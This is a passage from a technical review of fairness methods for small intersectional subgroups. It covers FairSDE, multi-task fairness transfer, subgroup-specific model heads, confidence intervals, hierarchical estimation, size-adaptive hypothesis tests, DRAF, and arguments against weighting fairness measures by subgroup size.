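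The greedy and optimization rules led to different choices of model in a trial on the eye scans, where the groups were men and women. The pooled model's AUC was 80.5% for group 1 and 82.0% for group 2, and the FairSDE model's was 82.2% and 83.1%. The greedy rule gave both groups the FairSDE model, which left a gap of 0.95 points. The optimization rule gave it only to group 1 and left group 2 with the pooled model. This met the rule's guarantee that no group does worse than under the pooled model, and it reduced the gap to 0.15 points, but group 2 missed a gain of 1.1 points.

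In another trial, the greedy rule kept the worse model for group 1. FairSDE was better for both groups on the test data, by 0.4 points for group 1 and 0.9 for group 2, but the pooled model looked better for group 1 on the validation data, which had only 300 patients. The resulting gap between the groups was 3.85 points, wider than with either model used for everyone.

### FairSDE's results

FairSDE was the only method in the study that raised both the overall score and the worst group's score in all ten comparisons with the pooled model, across three medical datasets and two sets of face photos. The worst group gained 0.4 to 0.9 points of AUC on the medical images and 0.5 to 3 points of accuracy on the faces. The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. For race on the eye scans, for example, the gain was half a point and the standard deviation was about one point.

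On the eye scans, plain heads beat FairSDE by 3.0 points for gender and 1.8 for race, and they were also better overall. The researchers note that groups are hard to tell apart by their eye scans, so the extra training goals may have had little effect. The fallback did not help because it only compares FairSDE with the pooled model. A developer could add plain heads as a third option, but when the validation set is small, comparing more models makes it more likely that the chosen one scored best by chance.

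Removing parts of FairSDE also gave mixed results. On the chest X-rays, the worst group's AUC was 81.55% without the centers, almost the same as the pooled model's 81.53%. Without the group-guessing network, it was 82.18%, slightly higher than with the complete method. On the face photos, both parts helped.

Like FAIR-MTL, FairSDE was tested only on groups defined by one attribute at a time, so it provides limited evidence about intersectional groups. The researchers correctly say that handling several attributes would add only a few thousand parameters, but the number of parameters is not the main difficulty when a combination of race, gender and age has only a few dozen images.

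### Combining labels from separate datasets

Few datasets record several attributes for the same people. Aguirre and Dredze (2023), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, used shared layers to get around this, for example when one dataset has gender labels and another has race labels. They tested combined attributes on gender and age instead, because they had a collection of online reviews that recorded both and could check the result.

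They trained a model to predict a review's sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and its topic. The two tasks shared the layers of a pre-trained language model, and each task had its own head. Women's and men's reviews therefore used the same head for each task. During training, one task's data had only gender labels and the other's had only age labels. Each task's loss included a penalty for unequal treatment of the groups labeled in its data, and both penalties adjusted the shared layers.

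The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. It also shows how unevenly the model treats the four gender-and-age subgroups. Among reviews with the same true label, this is the largest ratio between any two subgroups in how often they received a particular prediction. A ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment.

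| Training | Sentiment: F1 | Sentiment: largest ratio | Topic: F1 | Topic: largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no penalty | 84.5 | 2.6 | 91.9 | 4.1 |
| One task, penalty using both attributes | 85.6 | 2.2 | 92.1 | 2.8 |
| Two tasks, one attribute each | 84.1 | 1.8 | 91.6 | 2.3 |

Subgroups were treated most evenly when each task had only one attribute, even compared with training that used both attributes. The method does not guarantee this, since a model can treat genders equally and age groups equally but still treat combinations of the two unequally.

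The method's benefit for accuracy was less clear. In the topic data, women over 45 were the smallest subgroup, with about 1,580 training reviews. Their F1 score was 85.7 with no penalty, 86.6 with one attribute per task and 88.7 when training used both attributes. For sentiment, men under 35 had the lowest score, which fell from 83.1 to 82.4 under the two-task method.

The method also needs more labels than it first appears to, because Aguirre and Dredze chose their final models by measuring fairness on development data with demographic labels for the target task. In a related experiment, only the topic data had demographic labels during training. The largest ratio was 1.9 when they chose the sentiment model by its fairness on sentiment data. It was 2.4 when they used fairness on topic data instead, slightly worse than the 2.3 of ordinary training. Aguirre and Dredze recommend checking fairness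 on the target task whenever possible.

They also tried freezing the shared layers and training only the head. On a hate speech dataset grouped by race, the largest ratio fell from 5.1 to 2.0, but the F1 score dropped from 71.5 to 61.8. They explain that the frozen model was fairer because it performed equally badly for everyone, as its language features had never been adapted to hate speech.

### A new head for thirty subgroups

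*Beyond Demographic Balance* is the most direct test of combined attributes because it covers 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The researchers first trained a network to predict deaths, using 17,883 hospital stays. They then froze the shared layers, up to the network's 128 features, and replaced the output layer with one new head for all patients, trained on a sample with the same number of records from every subgroup.

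The method represents small and large subgroups equally but discards nearly all the data, because the smallest subgroup sets the size of the sample. That subgroup had 9 patients in the test set. If its share was the same in training, it had about 37 there, and the whole balanced sample had about 1,100 records. The new head has almost 198,000 parameters, compared with 129 for a plain linear head on the same features, so it could easily overfit a sample of that size.

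It did not obviously do so. The typical share of survivors whom the model wrongly flagged fell from about 23% to 18% for Medicaid patients, 31% to 23% for Medicare patients and 23% to 18% for the rest. The model still caught about 80% or more of the deaths in each group. Giving more weight to underrepresented records, a common alternative, brought false alarms close to zero but caught only about 15% to 45% of deaths across ethnic groups, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the other methods.

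These comparisons with the original model divide patients by one attribute at a time. For the 30 combinations of attributes, the study reports results only for the new head, which caught 17 of 18 deaths among Black women with Medicare and two of five among Black women in the "other" insurance category. Without the original model's results for the same combinations, a reader cannot tell whether the new head did better or worse for any of them.

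## Judging models on subgroups with few people

Results from the original model for the same 30 combinations would have shown little, because at least half of those subgroups had five deaths or fewer. If a model catches two deaths out of five, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%, by a standard exact calculation. Sparse data therefore makes it hard to tell when a model harms a small subgroup, as well as hard to train a model for that subgroup. For this reason, *Beyond Demographic Balance* limits its main comparison to subgroups with at least 100 patients and five deaths, though one of those still had too few deaths for a precise estimate.

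### How wide the margins are

A measured accuracy is an average over the people in the test set, so it becomes less precise as that set shrinks. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of people)

For a measured accuracy of 80%, it gives:

| People tested | Margin of error, in points | Plausible range for true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
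| 25 | 15.7 | 64% to 96% |
| 100 | 7.8 | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | 3.9 | 76% to 84% |
| 2,500 | 1.6 | 78% to 82% |

Himmelreich and colleagues point out that the measured accuracy for a subgroup of one can only be 0% or 100%. The formula then gives a margin of error of zero, although we can learn almost nothing about the true accuracy from one person.

With margins this wide, a test can miss real harm. Suppose a model is correct for 80% of people overall but only 65% of a subgroup, and a developer tests it on 25 members of that subgroup. The developer flags the model if it is correct for 16 or fewer of them, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if its true accuracy for the subgroup were 80%. This test would still fail to flag the harmful model 47% of the time.

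Decisions to approve or refuse people have the same problem. Suppose a model refuses half of all applicants and all four members of a subgroup. If it treated them like everyone else, it would still refuse all four about 6% of the time, so even refusing the whole subgroup is not statistically significant by the usual 5% standard.

Software for checking models often leaves out the smallest subgroups. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, lets the user set a minimum subgroup size and a maximum number of attributes to combine, and it attaches a confidence interval to every result. These features help prevent false alarms, but the minimum size leaves smaller subgroups unchecked.

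### Estimating a subgroup's rate from other groups

A developer can instead use other groups' records to estimate a subgroup's outcomes, much as a shared model uses them to make predictions. Foulds and colleagues tried this in 2018 on the Adult data and on records from COMPAS, a system for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They defined subgroups by combinations of gender, race and nationality in Adult, and of gender and race in COMPAS.

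Their main fairness measure, ε (epsilon), is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two subgroups' chances of the same outcome. Equal treatment gives an ε of 0. An ε of 0.22 corresponds to the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of discrimination. Estimating these chances from raw counts can make the measure unusable for small subgroups, because the ratio is infinite if none of a subgroup's five people received an outcome that people in another subgroup did.

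The researchers compared several ways of estimating each subgroup's rate:

- **Counts:** the raw share, or a smoothed one that adds imaginary people to each outcome. Adding one person to each turns 0 out of 5 into 1 out of 7, or 14%.
- **Naive Bayes:** a simple model that treats the attributes as unrelated among people with the same outcome.
- **Logistic regression:** a model that adds a score for each attribute, so the estimate for Black women combines what the data show about Black people and about women.
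- **A small neural network:** a model that can also learn patterns specific to a combination.
- **Hierarchical logistic regression:** a model that starts from the regression's estimate and moves away from it as the subgroup's own records accumulate.

They fitted most of these models in two ways. The first kept only the best setting, and the second, the Bayesian approach, averaged over all plausible settings, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. The spread of those settings shows how uncertain the estimate is. Finally, they combined all the models into one weighted average.

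To test the methods on scarce data, they estimated ε from 1% of each dataset and compared it with the value from the full dataset. The table shows the average error.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Smoothed counts | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Logistic regression, Bayesian | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Hierarchical regression, Bayesian | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Average of all models | 1.49 | 0.84 |

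An error of 2.11 means the estimated ratio between subgroups was wrong by a factor of about eight, and an error of 0.34 means a factor of 1.4. The neural network did worse than the smoothed counts on both datasets. Foulds and colleagues recommend the hierarchical model because it was the most consistent.

The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers had already merged the smallest racial categories, such as Native American, into "other". The benchmark was also the median of all the models' estimates on the full data, which favors methods whose estimates are close to the others'.

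The COMPAS case study compared ε for defendants' actual reoffending within two years with ε for the system's risk labels. The hierarchical model estimated that ε was about 0.5 higher for the risk labels, with a 50% chance that the increase was between 0.35 and 0.65. The largest ratio between subgroups was therefore about 1.65 times as large in the risk labels as in the outcomes. With the full data, all the models estimated an increase. With small samples, some estimated that COMPAS had widened the gap and others that it had narrowed it.

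### A test that adapts to subgroup size

These estimates still leave someone to decide how large a gap must be before it counts as unfair. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replaced that threshold with a significance test, which works as follows:

1. Count the people whom the model approves and refuses, inside the subgroup and outside it. This gives four counts.
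2. If every count is at least 30, calculate the gap between the two approval rates and the standard 95% interval around it.
3. Otherwise, add one imaginary person to each count and draw many sets of rates that are plausible given the results. Calculate the gap for each set and keep the middle 95%. Statisticians call this a Dirichlet-multinomial estimate.
4. Report a violation if the interval excludes zero.

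The researchers trained a classifier on each of several datasets and checked every combination of up to three attributes. The table shows intervals for four groups in the Adult data, where "approval" means the model predicts a high income. A negative gap means the group gets this prediction less often than everyone else.

| Group | People tested | Standard interval, in points | Small-sample interval, in points |
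|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 18, "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The model did not predict a high income for either of the two young women, so their rate is zero and the standard interval around it has no width, which is far too narrow for a group of two. The two methods give nearly the same interval once a group has a few hundred members.

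The small-sample interval adds equal numbers of imaginary people with high and low predicted incomes, which pulls a tiny group's rate toward 50%. The model predicts a high income for only about 20% of everyone else, so the interval for the two women extends far above zero. When Ferrara and colleagues based the imaginary people on the training data instead, the interval became −24.0 to 1.4. With only two people in the group, the interval depends more on the starting assumption than on the data.

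The test gave steadier results than a fixed limit of 10 points. For one small subgroup in the COMPAS data, the fixed limit flagged a violation in about half of 20 random splits, while the test gave the same result in all 20. In a large group in the Adult data, the test also detected a gap below the limit.

### The smallest subgroup a test can protect

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how many people in a subgroup a model must refuse before their test reports a violation. For a subgroup of 10, the minimum is six if the model refuses 30% of everyone, eight if it refuses 40%, and nine if it refuses half.

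Below a certain size, no pattern of refusals is enough. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls this the "no-power zone". If the overall refusal rate is *r* and the rest of the population is large, refusing all *n* members of a subgroup counts as a violation only when *r* to the power *n* + 1 is below 0.025. The smallest subgroups that meet this condition are:

| Share of everyone refused | Smallest subgroup for which total refusal is a violation |
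|---|---|
| 30% | 3 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 71 |

The last rows describe selective decisions such as hiring. If a model rejects 95% of applicants overall, it could reject all 70 Black women who applied without failing the test.

Checking many subgroups raises the minimum subgroup size further. At a 5% false-alarm rate, testing 40 subgroups would produce about two false alarms even if the model treated everyone alike. Dividing the 5% among the 40 tests to limit false alarms raises the minimum from 5 to 10 people when the model refuses half of all people, and from 35 to 70 when it refuses 90%.

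A test that finds no significant gap is therefore weak evidence of fairness in a small subgroup, and it becomes dangerous when developers build it into training. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* does this with a measure called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. In the table above, White women over 65 have an excess of 11.5 points, and the 12 Asian and Pacific Islander men have none. The training method penalizes a model mainly for gaps larger than chance could explain.

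Gaps that are not statistically significant may be noise, and training a model to close them can make it useless. On a German credit dataset with 500 training records and 32 subgroups, almost none of the gaps in how often the model approved creditworthy people were significant. When the researchers removed the significance threshold and put heavy weight on fairness, the model's prediction loss rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is the loss of a model that gives everyone a 50% chance of being creditworthy.

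Among models that at least halved the average significant excess, the method with the threshold had a lower prediction loss than every alternative on all five datasets. However, the average significant excess also counts an unconfirmed gap as zero. The paper acknowledges that a real disparity in a small subgroup can stay unconfirmed, and that the method then does not apply the correction that would reduce it.

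### Controlling collections of subgroups

When individual subgroups are too small to check, a developer can require fairness across larger collections that contain them. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines a collection as any union of subgroups, such as all women or everyone who is both Black and over 40. Its method, DRAF, requires similar predictions for people inside and outside each collection on a chosen list. The list includes every group defined by one or two attributes, plus any combination of all the attributes that holds more than a set share of the data.

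An adversary is a small model trained to predict, from the main model's output, who belongs to a collection. If it fails, the main model's predictions look alike inside and outside the collection. Training one adversary per collection would be too slow for hundreds of collections, so DRAF uses a single adversary. DRAF gives each person a score that combines their memberships in all the collections, with a weight on each collection, and trains the adversary to predict that score from the main model's output. Training first adjusts the adversary and the weights to expose the largest difference, then adjusts the main model to reduce it while keeping its predictions accurate. These two steps alternate throughout training.

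Lee and colleagues also prove that the error in the measured gap depends mainly on the size of the smallest collection on the list. The error depends only logarithmically on the number of collections, so a developer can add many large collections without increasing it much.

On datasets where most subgroups were large, DRAF did about as well as the best existing methods. But on the dataset of US communities, where almost every subgroup is tiny, it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on single attributes than two rival methods. It also beat one of them on fairness to full combinations of attributes, but not the other, which targets those combinations directly.

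The cutoff for that dataset was 1%, so only about five of the 1,180 occupied combinations were on the list. The others were protected only as parts of larger groups, which can hide harm just as single attributes can. Suppose three two-valued attributes divide people into eight equal subgroups, and a model approves everyone in four of them and nobody in the other four. The four can be chosen so that every group defined by one or two attributes has an approval rate of exactly 50%, so a list that stops at pairs of attributes would miss the problem.

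Like the measure from Kearns and colleagues, the score for full combinations multiplies each subgroup's gap by its share of the data, so it cannot reveal such harm in a tiny subgroup either.

### The case against weighting by size

Himmelreich and colleagues object to such weighting on moral as well as statistical grounds. They set three requirements for a fairness measure and argue that the one from Kearns and colleagues fails two of them, minimal justice and good incentives:

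- **Minimal justice:** the standard of fairness should not be lower for groups that already face discrimination. Under the weighted measure, a group one tenth the size of another can have a gap ten times as large and still pass. If the permitted score is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the data has no protection at all.
- **Consistency:** a measure should apply one idea of fairness throughout. If fairness means equal treatment, an exception for small numbers of people contradicts it. This objection concerns a different measure, by Molina and Loiseau (2022), which allows severe discrimination as long as it affects few enough people.
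- **Good incentives:** collecting more data should not make a model look less fair. Suppose that a model is 15% accurate for a group and 85% accurate overall. The score is 0.007 if the group makes up 1% of the data and 0.014 if it makes up 2%. With a limit of 0.01, a developer could pass by leaving the extra people out.

They tested the last point by training models on growing samples of small subgroups. On the Adult and bank marketing data, measured unfairness rose for every small subgroup as they added its records. It also usually rose on two other datasets.

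Kearns and colleagues weight each group's gap by the group's share of the people tested because nobody can estimate a gap reliably for a tiny group. But reliability depends on the number of people tested, not their share. A group that makes up 0.5% of a million people has 5,000 members, enough to estimate its approval rate to within 1.4 points, yet the weighted measure still divides its gap by 200.

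The score could also be defended as a measure of the total harm a model does, since a gap that affects more people does more harm. That may be useful for comparing two models' overall effects, but it cannot show whether a particular subgroup is treated acceptably.

A newer measure, *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026), calculates how much a model's predictions reveal about people's combined attributes. It also weights each subgroup by its share of the population. If a model approves half of all people but nobody in a particular subgroup, that subgroup adds about 0.17 to the score when it makes up 25% of the population and 0.0017 when it makes up 0.25%.

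Himmelreich and colleagues propose setting a minimum accuracy that every group must reach, whatever its size. They describe two tests. The optimist presumes that a model is fair and rejects it only if the top of some group's interval falls below the minimum. The pessimist presumes that it is unfair and accepts it only if the bottom of every group's interval is above the minimum. Here is a model with a measured accuracy of 70% for a subgroup, when the minimum is 75%:

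| People tested | Interval | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55% to 85% | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2,500 | 68.5% to 71.5% | Rejects | Rejects |

The researchers acknowledge that the optimist's test gives developers a reason to avoid collecting data, but in their experiments on 18 datasets, scores on both tests tended to rise with more data. The two tests also differ in which group comes closest to failing. In the Adult data, it was 4,256 white men in their fifties on the optimist's test and 10 men in their sixties of "other" race on the pessimist's.

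These tests use the standard formula, so they have the same problem with extreme results. A subgroup of one person with a correct prediction has a measured accuracy of 100% and a margin of error of zero, so it would pass even the pessimist's test. The small-sample method from Ferrara and colleagues could fix this. The minimum also allows large accuracy gaps between subgroups that meet it, which someone who understands fairness as equality would reject.

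### Choosing a model with the same few people

This problem is worse for a developer choosing between a separate model and a shared one, because the difference between two models is usually smaller than the gap an audit is meant to detect. If the separate model is right and the shared one wrong for 10% of a subgroup, and the reverse is true for 5%, the separate model is 5 points more accurate. Detecting this difference 80% of the time would take about 470 test records from the subgroup. With 25 records, the models would typically disagree on four people, and even if the separate model were right about all four, the result would not be significant.

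When a subgroup has too few people to show whether a separate or shared model is better, the choice depends on which model the developer uses by default, as it did in Ustun and colleagues' trees. Picking the higher-scoring model avoids a default but leaves the choice to chance, as when FairSDE kept the worse model for one group of eye patients.

Borrowing strength from other groups makes the measurements steadier, but it can also smooth away the harm that the developer is looking for. Suppose that a shared model is wrong about half of all Black women, while the error rates for Black men and white women suggest a figure of 20%. If a hierarchical estimate gives that suggested figure as much weight as 20 people's records, the results would be:

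| Black women tested | Errors | Raw error rate | Estimate with borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 35% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 45% |
| 500 | 250 | 50% | 49% |

The borrowed estimate hides half of a subgroup's excess error when the subgroup has 20 records and very little when it has 500, so it understates harm most for the smallest subgroups, which need the estimate most. It also assumes, as the shared model does, that a subgroup resembles its parent groups, so an estimate that favors the shared model is weak evidence for that assumption. Developers should report the raw counts next to the estimate. A large difference between them is a reason to collect more records from the subgroup.

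Separate and shared models also differ in how many of a subgroup's records they leave for testing. With 25 records and a 60/20/20 split, only five are left for testing, and a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 35 percentage points. A shared model gains little from 15 extra training records among thousands, so a developer could use all 25 for testing and cut the margin to 16 points. A separate model needs the subgroup's records for training. Cross-validation would use each record for both training and testing, but it would test several slightly different models, each trained on even fewer people than the final one.
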